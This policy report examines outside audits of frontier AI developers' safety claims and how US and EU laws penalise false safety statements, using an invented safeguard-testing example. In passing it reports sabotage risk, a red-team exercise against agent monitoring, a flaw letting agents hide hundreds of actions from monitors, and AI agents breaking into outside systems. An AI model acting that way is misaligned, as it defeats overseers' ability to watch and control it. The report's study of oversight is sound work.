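Suppose the invented developer reports that its safeguards stopped all 3,000 prohibited requests in its test, and makes a Grade 2 claim that their failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

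An AAL-1 auditor could send 500 requests of its own through the API. If the safeguards stopped them all, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 170. This would be consistent with the developer's claim but would not independently confirm it. Refuting the claim would be easier. If the 500 requests were of the kind the claim describes and three got through, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce three or more failures only about 1.4% of the time. The auditor would still be relying on the developer's word that it had scored the original 3,000 answers correctly and had not discarded an earlier, worse run.

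An AAL-2 auditor could check the scoring. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at this level to see samples of test logs, but a sample would not be enough. If the developer had scored a single harmful answer as safe, correcting it would weaken the bound to about 1 in 630, and the claim would no longer qualify for Grade 2. An auditor who rescored a random tenth of the answers would miss that error nine times out of ten. The auditor should ask for all 3,000 answers. Rescoring them at two minutes each would take 100 hours, which is manageable in an audit that lasts months.

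The AAL-2 auditor could also search the logs for abandoned runs, confirm that the tested model is the one on sale, and draw 3,000 new requests the same way the developer did. If the safeguards stopped all of these too, the combined 6,000 clean tests would support a bound of 1 in 1,000 at more than 99% confidence. That would meet Grade 3's requirements for statistical evidence and outside reproduction. The developer would still have to show that the test conditions match real use, and the auditor could not rule out a deliberately hidden failed run.

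### What outside evaluators had done by December 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model secretly works against the company. To review the pilot report, METR saw unredacted internal material, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees.

METR did more such work in 2026. In March, it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. That month it also published the results of a three-week exercise in which a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and noted that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how staff used the company's models. For a wider *Frontier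 Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before they answer.

Between 21 July and 11 August, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitored its own agents. They worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

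In September, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late, because a model may cause serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

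Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a narrower task and needs approval to publish. A company that can block publication can create the same bias as one that publishes only its best test results, even if the evaluator is honest.

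OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

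Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

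The kind of access AAL-2 requires therefore seems to have arrived a few months later than Brundage and colleagues forecast. METR's access at Anthropic is probably deep enough for an AAL-2 audit, but to complete one METR would also have to reproduce the company's tests and check practice across several departments. OpenAI's programme is harder to assign to a level because each assessor has a separate, limited task.

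Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 looks unlikely. An AAL-3 auditor must be able to fully access every model, interview all relevant staff and read internal messages about safety. Anthropic withholds its architecture, and OpenAI restricts interviews and access to messages. AAL-4 is further off, since it needs hardware and cryptographic tools that researchers had tried only on small models as of January. However, Brundage and colleagues made both forecasts conditional on significant investment starting soon.

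### What the new rules require

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains the duties under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. From 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains each deviation. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

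Levi and colleagues mention no minimum depth for the audit. The reference to accepted standards does not set one either, because in January there were no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. Unless such criteria are agreed on before 2028, an auditor who spent three weeks reading documents and one who spent six months repeating tests could both report substantial compliance.

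The Illinois audit also has a different purpose from a graded claim. The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the law, which includes following its own safety framework. A company with weak safeguards and a vague framework might pass. In the invented example, the auditor would have a clear reason to check the 1 in 1,000 figure only if the developer had committed to that figure in its framework.

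California began by regulating the auditors. In September, the governor signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The second question suggests that neither law specifies how deep an audit must be.

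In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A company could plausibly keep that promise with an AAL-1 audit or something lighter. OpenAI said its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it plausible that the agreements meet the accord, but says they do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access.

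### Who pays the auditor and who chooses

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

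Brundage and colleagues propose that the fee must not depend on the findings, that lead auditors must not own shares in the company, and that an audit firm should not earn too much of its income from one client. (Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15%, which may be impractical with so few frontier developers.) They admit that these rules are not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. At AAL-3 they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company, and they want progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026.

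METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access and free use of models from the companies. Refusing payment removes the fee as a motive for leniency, but a company could still end the access. The problem would be smaller if a regulator chose the auditor or a company had to explain publicly why it had dismissed one.

### Too few people for the work

Security specialists disagreed about METR's team at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His objection is strong against any claim that METR can vouch for the whole company, but weaker against a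 narrow claim that a few people could check by rescoring 3,000 answers and running another 3,000 tests.

The shortage also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its blind spots could affect what the public knows about both. Many qualified people used to work at these companies and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest they could do limited technical work under a lead auditor with no stake. They also want large accounting firms to team up with specialist evaluators, and academics to train as part-time auditors.

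The risk of being sued over an unfavourable report could also discourage auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour narrow legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. It is reasonable to treat their optimism with some caution, since Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for audits. One of AVERI's funders is the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

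### Audits that become checklists

Companies that know exactly what an auditor will check can satisfy the checklist and neglect everything else. AI also changes within months, while formal standards often take years to update. But if auditors have complete freedom, companies can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit and let auditors choose and change the methods. They also want a body modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the work of company auditors. The inspectors could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions.

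Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This suits graded claims, because a number and stated conditions give the evaluator something definite to disprove. However, the developer still chooses what to claim and, as with a Common Criteria certificate, could earn a good result for a claim that covers very little. Auditors therefore also need the freedom to investigate risks the developer has not mentioned.

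### Secrets that auditors need to see

Some information that would help an auditor could also help a competitor, a thief or someone trying to build a weapon, so companies have legitimate reasons to restrict it. But the same restrictions can hide poor work. After the summer pilot at OpenAI, the company received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. METR's later terms at Anthropic are better in this respect because METR can at least tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction.

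Restrictions on staff can matter as much as restrictions on documents. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whatever the reason, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an auditor about an abandoned test.

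Other industries have ways to share secrets with outsiders. For example, companies planning a merger often let a small separate team see confidential files in a controlled environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, in which the board and sometimes regulators would receive the full audit report and the public would receive a summary. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, may eventually let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else, but they still need too much computing power to be practical at this scale.

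If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. In the invented example, an auditor who asked for the records of abandoned runs and did not get them would report that the developer had failed to support its Grade 2 claim.

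## What the law punishes now and what has been proposed

When a developer's evidence does not support its safety claim, the law can punish the developer mainly for making a false statement. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already allow fines for false or misleading statements about the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three ties the size of the penalty to how confident the developer claimed to be. Early versions of SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, came closer, because they would have exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could certify, to a stated standard, that its model was not dangerous.

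### What a developer gained by certifying safety

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and other models likely to perform about as well. The April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows the original wording alongside the first major amendments.

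In the original wording, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause extreme harm that would be much harder to cause without it. Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model, including further training and the removal of its safeguards.

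"Reasonably exclude" was in effect a verbal confidence grade, and the bill's only one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, lists the duties of a developer that could not reach that grade. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, follow official and industry guidance, and adopt a detailed safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to put safeguards in place against critical harms, and it then had to certify its compliance every year. A developer that made the determination before training avoided nearly all of these duties.

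The determination was an inability argument, because it depended on what the model could not do. Safeguards did not count towards it, because the developer had to assume that someone might remove them. In the invented example, a claim that safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests would not have helped the developer qualify, however strong the evidence.

A developer could also make the determination without new tests for dangerous abilities if its model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had a determination, and would be no more capable in general. An error in one determination could therefore have spread to later ones.

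A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the requirement a catch-22. It argued that a developer had to make the determination before training a model but could not test a model it had not yet trained. The committee replied that the bill only required the developer to decide whether it could make the determination. A developer that could not was free to train the model under the full set of duties, then test it and try again. The committee expected most developers to be in that position. The committee's reply answers the claim that the bill banned training, but it also means the exemption would have been of little use before training except for fairly weak models.

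Under the bill, a developer that made a good-faith error before training still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. But a determination was unreasonable, and gave no protection, if it was wrong because the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. Such a weakness, which safety cases call a defeater, was foreseeable if certain official or independent bodies, or another developer of a comparable model, had identified it by the time of release.

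Developers would have assessed themselves under these rules. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but told the committee that large technology companies should not be "grading their own homework", and asked for audits by the state or by certified outsiders. The final bill required an independent audit every year from 2026.

### From "reasonably exclude" to reasonable care

The April amendments renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made clear that seeking one was optional. They kept the "reasonably exclude" test, which later amendments replaced with "reasonable assurance". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reports that opponents told the public that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called such confidence "virtually impossible". But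 the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or even practical certainty.

The critics were wrong about the bill's text, but they identified a real difficulty. Brookings accepts that it is hard to draw out everything a frontier model can do and that good practice for doing so is still developing. A developer could not have known from the bill how many tests, or what kind, would amount to reasonable assurance, and AI safety had no profession like auditing to settle the question.

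The version that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 dropped the exemption and required every covered developer to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Brookings expected the change to make safety work less rigorous. It also expected the law to become more predictable, because courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for hundreds of years.

Reasonable assurance concerns how sure the developer is entitled to be, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. Suppose the invented developer and all its competitors each test their safeguards on 500 prohibited requests, and the invented developer sees no failures. A court might find that it took reasonable care, although 500 clean tests are far too few to support its claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. A standard based on assurance could have required more testing than anyone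 in the industry was doing.

The quality of the evidence could still have mattered under the final bill. It listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- the rigour with which it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks.

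These were "relevant but not conclusive". Excellent tests would have strengthened a developer's defence in court, but the developer could not have known in advance by how much. Under the earlier versions, a developer could tell which duties it would avoid by meeting the standard.

The final bill also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model remained available plus five years. The records would have given an investigator much more evidence than SB 53's rule on redacted information does.

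The April text set penalties of up to 10% of what the developer had spent on the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The final bill kept these percentages but applied them only to the cost of the computing power used in training. Since that cost had to exceed $100 million for a newly trained model to be covered, the maximum for a first violation would have been more than $10 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, or property loss or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. According to Brookings, Anthropic had asked for the state to wait until harm was imminent or had occurred. An overstated safety claim discovered before it caused such harm or posed such a threat would therefore not have triggered the bill's largest penalties.

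### The dispute over perjury

In the spring of 2024, a developer that made the determination had to certify its basis under penalty of perjury. If it did so after training, it also had to certify the methods and results of its capability tests. A developer without the exemption had to submit a yearly certificate of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate had to assess the risk that the safety protocol might not prevent harm even if everyone followed it.

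The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Other critics argued that developers could not do what the certificate required and would face prison for getting it wrong. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told the Senate committee that the certification requirements were "hopelessly unworkable" because developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm, including harm from others' use of the model.

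Wiener's reply relied on the definition of perjury. In California, a prosecutor must prove that the person wilfully stated something as true while knowing it to be false. "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury," he wrote. In the invented example, the chief technology officer could be guilty of perjury if she certified that the safeguards stopped all 3,000 test requests after a colleague had shown her a log with two failures, because she would be stating a fact she knew to be false. If there were no failures and she certified that she expected a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, she would not have committed perjury even if the rate in real use turned out to be 1 in 100.

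Wiener was right about the law, but his reply doesn't fully answer the worry. A certificate that a developer can "reasonably exclude" a danger states a judgment, and after a disaster a prosecutor might argue that nobody could sincerely have believed it. Brookings reports that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor would use the provision this way. It adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win a conviction even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove.

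The legislature replaced the threat of perjury with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubts that the change would have made much difference. The final bill still required an officer to sign an annual statement and describe how they had verified it, including what they had read, what testing supported it and which outsiders they had relied on. For a graded claim, that description might have been more useful than the threat of perjury, because an investigator could check it without proving what the officer believed.

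Perjury also could not cover a developer that sincerely believed a claim on poor evidence, a limit its critics seldom discussed. Such beliefs are probably a more common problem with confident safety claims than deliberate lying. Civil rules can cover these cases if they require a belief to be reasonable as well as sincere.

### False statements under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law relies on disclosure by developers, and its false-statement clause is the main protection against false disclosures.

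The clause bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from making such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

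The clause is stricter than perjury because a statement must be both made in good faith and reasonable to be exempt. In the invented example, the developer might sincerely report 3,000 clean tests although nobody had checked whether the scoring software detected harmful answers. It would have acted in good faith, but a court could decide that relying on unchecked software was unreasonable. A developer that had checked the software, found it accurate and still turned out to be wrong would have a good defence.

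The word "misleading" extends the clause to statements that are literally true. The developer could report that its safeguards stopped all 3,000 requests and leave out four earlier runs in which some had got through. The report would be accurate, but most readers would draw the wrong conclusion about the safeguards. The clause still covers only statements about catastrophic risk, so it would probably apply if the prohibited requests were for biological weapons, but would not apply if they were for insults.

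The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the developer's own framework. Only large frontier developers are subject to this penalty. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also binds smaller developers, but this section sets no fine for those that break it.

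For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The maximum was $10 million until the last weeks before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the cut among several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents, including the exemption for good-faith and reasonable statements and the removal of independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

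Without those audits, the state depends heavily on insiders to learn that a statement is false. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation to the attorney general if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The amendments removed this protection for contractors. In the invented example, the law would therefore protect an employee who ran the abandoned tests and reported them, but not a contractor who did the same.

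*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains the reasoning behind this design. Policymakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence they lack by having companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the results, while giving the government powers to verify what the companies say.

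The false-statement clause depends on the second half of that arrangement. SB 53 sets no standards for the content of risk assessments, so an official who doubts a developer's conclusion has no required method to compare it with. Ziosi says California still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be, and will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. More detailed frameworks would also make false statements easier to prove. If a developer promises in its framework to run 3,000 tests of a particular kind before release, an investigator can ask to see all the results.

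### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill than SB 53 and ended up close to it. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. According to her announcement, the state's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to submit required reports or make false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum for a repeat violation is therefore three times California's, but the penalties are no higher for overstating confidence than for other false statements.

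The EU's fines can be far larger. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The Commission can impose these fines on a provider that breaks its duties under the Act, refuses access to a model for an evaluation, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the Commission asked the invented developer for all its safeguard tests and received only the successful run, the response would be incomplete, and the Commission would not have to argue about whether the omission was misleading. This part of the article covers information that a provider gives to the regulator,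 so the Commission could fine a company for an overstated claim in a public system card only if the claim breached some other duty under the Act.

In setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate. It must also take into account commitments the provider made under a code of practice. A developer that documented its tests and safety margin in line with the Code might therefore receive a smaller fine, but the article does not mention the level of confidence in a safety claim.

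No fine or court ruling under any of these false-statement rules appears to be public so far. The rules are new, and the Commission's power to fine these providers began only in August 2026. As a result, nobody knows how a court will apply "reasonable under the circumstances" to a test of an AI model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress proposed several federal laws in 2026. A 269-page discussion draft from June, called the Great American AI Act, would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and obtain a form of outside audit, and barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

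The more developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors and shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and is pending in committee. The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model, much as SB 53 does. In that report, a developer could not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or knowingly convey a false impression about a required subject.

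The word "knowingly" would make the federal ban weaker than California's in one respect. The government would have to show under the FRONTIER Act that the developer knew its statement was inaccurate, while a developer may be liable under SB 53 even for a baseless claim it sincerely believed. The FRONTIER Act also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but this adds little, because a developer can hardly make a statement in good faith while knowing it is inaccurate.

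The difference matters because the federal law could replace the state rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. If that standard displaced SB 53's clause, careless claims would become harder to punish.

Penalties for deliberate false claims would increase. The maximum is again $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues would count as a separate one. If a court treated an uncorrected statement in a published report as a continuing violation, the penalty for 90 days could reach $90 million.

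The largest companies would also have to hire a licensed assessor, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. This duty would apply to "very large frontier developers", those that over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The assessment would go further than the Illinois audits, which mainly check compliance. Measures would be adequate if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

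That definition requires the assessor to consider probabilities, but the bill does not require them to state their confidence in those probabilities. A model whose risk is well established as low would receive the same verdict as one whose risk seems equally low but is poorly understood.

The developer would have to respond to each assessment with its own report, and could be fined for any material misrepresentation or omission in that report. This provision does not use the word "knowingly", so the most closely supervised document would also be subject to the stricter rule.

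The assessor could lose its licence for an honest mistake. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model the assessor had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the assessor had identified the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have seven days to report it. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Losing its licence would therefore be the assessor's main penalty for approving a claim too readily.

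### Orders to stop a model

The heaviest penalties in the FRONTIER Act would be for violating orders from the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, each violation could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million per day, and a wilful violation could bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison.

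The Secretary could issue an order even if the developer had said nothing false. The Secretary would have to explain the factual basis for a final order and apply any relevant technical methods the department had published. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending", and sets no probability. The government would therefore have to judge the risk under uncertainty without stating a confidence level, as developers do now.

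The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let a court halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and senators have been working on their own draft. A court would probably act more slowly than a department, but the developer could defend its evidence before an independent judge. A safety case with clearly stated confidence and known doubts would be useful in such a hearing.

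### Whether any penalty depends on the confidence claimed

The table compares the rules on statements. It leaves out penalties for disobeying a shutdown order.

| Rule | Statement covered | Mental state required | Maximum penalty | Does the penalty vary with the confidence claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 text (never law) | Certified basis for the safety exemption; annual certificate of compliance | Knowing falsehood | Imprisonment for perjury | No, but meeting the "reasonably exclude" standard removed most duties |
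| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Signed annual statement of compliance | That of California's general rules on lying to the government | Set by those general rules; separate penalties of 10% of computing cost, or 30% for repeats, for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat | No |
| SB 53 (in force) | Statements about catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, also about their own frameworks | None stated, but good-faith and reasonable statements are exempt | $1 million per violation, for large developers | No; it varies with severity |
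| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | False statements by large developers | Modelled on SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No; it rises for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (in force) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the regulator | Intention or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No; it varies with the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement |
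| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Reports on new models; the largest developers' responses to assessments | Knowledge for reports on new models; none stated for the responses | $1 million per violation per day | No |

No rule in force makes the penalty depend on the confidence claimed, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. A court applying SB 53 could decide that a very confident false claim was a more severe violation than a cautious one, and the Commission could treat it as a more serious infringement, but neither law requires them to.

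Confidence is more likely to affect whether a developer is liable at all. Under SB 53, the developer's statement must be reasonable under the circumstances, and a stronger statement presumably needs stronger evidence. With 3,000 clean tests, the invented developer could reasonably claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but not at 99%. If a court found either claim materially false and unreasonable, though, the maximum penalty for that violation would be the same $1 million.

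## How penalties could depend on the grade claimed

A legislature could make the penalty for a wrong safety claim rise with the grade claimed. It would first have to decide which wrong claims to penalize, because a developer can be wrong through dishonesty, carelessness or bad luck, and US securities and advertising law already treats these cases differently. A fine much smaller than the profit from a higher grade would do little to deter wrong claims, while a very large one may give developers reasons to test less or say less.

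### Known to be false, careless, or reasonable but wrong

Suppose the invented developer makes its Grade 2 claim, that its safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests, after 3,000 tests with no recorded failures. In real use the safeguards turn out to fail on 1 in 100. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The developer knew the claim was false, because staff had seen failures and deleted them.
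- The developer was careless. Nobody checked whether the scoring software recognised harmful answers in languages other than English, and it did not.
- The developer was reasonable but wrong. The tests were sound and the records complete, but attackers later invented a method that nobody had foreseen.

The public faces the same danger in each case. A law that punished all three alike would be simple and would give developers the strongest reason to be right. But it would also punish honest developers for doubts they had stated, since a developer who claims 95% confidence admits that the claim may be wrong.

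### How US law already varies liability

A company that sells shares to the public must first file a registration statement describing its business. Section 11 of the Securities Act, found in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets buyers sue if that document misstated a material fact or left out one it had to include. The company is liable even if it was careful. The law firm Simpson Thacher notes that a company's liability can be "virtually absolute" and extends to innocent misstatements. Section 11 caps what buyers can recover at the price at which the company offered the shares.

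Directors, accountants and the banks that sell the shares escape liability if they prove that they investigated reasonably and reasonably believed the statement was true. For a part of the document that rests on an expert's authority, people other than that expert do not have to investigate. They need to show only that they did not doubt it and had no reasonable ground to. If a legislature copied this for AI, an executive could rely on an outside evaluator's test results, the evaluator would be liable for careless testing, and the developer would be liable for the whole report.

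Rule 10b-5 covers false statements about any security, in any setting, but a violation is harder to prove. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that a buyer suing under Section 11 has to show only a material misstatement or omission. A suit under Section 10(b), the statute behind Rule 10b-5, also requires proof of scienter, a guilty state of mind such as an intent to deceive. The Court allowed buyers to use both laws against the same document. A company therefore faces the stricter rule for a formal filing that buyers rely on at a known moment, and only the looser one for everything else it says. Unlike an executive's interview, a model report filed at release resembles the formal filing.

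Many safety claims are opinions, such as "we judge the risk to be low". The Supreme Court considered opinions under Section 11 in *Omnicare* (2015). According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare* (2015), a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because events prove it wrong. The company may still be liable if it left out important facts about how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. By the same reasoning, a developer that called its model's risk low could be wrong without being liable, unless it had concealed that it ran no relevant tests.

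Forecasts get more protection. Under the U.S. Code, a company that already files regular reports is not liable to private plaintiffs for a forward-looking statement if it labels it as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the outcome. Even without the warnings, the plaintiff has to prove that an executive who made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. Because either protection is enough on its own, some courts have held that good warnings protect even a company that knew its forecast was wrong. A matching provision of the U.S. Code applies to suits under the Securities Act.

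The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, when investors know least about a company. Lawmakers who wrote a similar rule for AI might exclude the first release of a new kind of model for the same reason. They would also have to add a duty to update safety claims, which the securities rule does not impose on forecasts, because a safety claim can become dangerously out of date within weeks of a new attack.

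The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, adds criminal penalties for individuals. Chief executives and chief financial officers must certify that their company's periodic reports fairly present its finances in all material respects. According to the U.S. Code's *Securities and commodities fraud* chapter, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. The limits rise to $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so wilfully, but neither penalty applies to an officer who signs carelessly.

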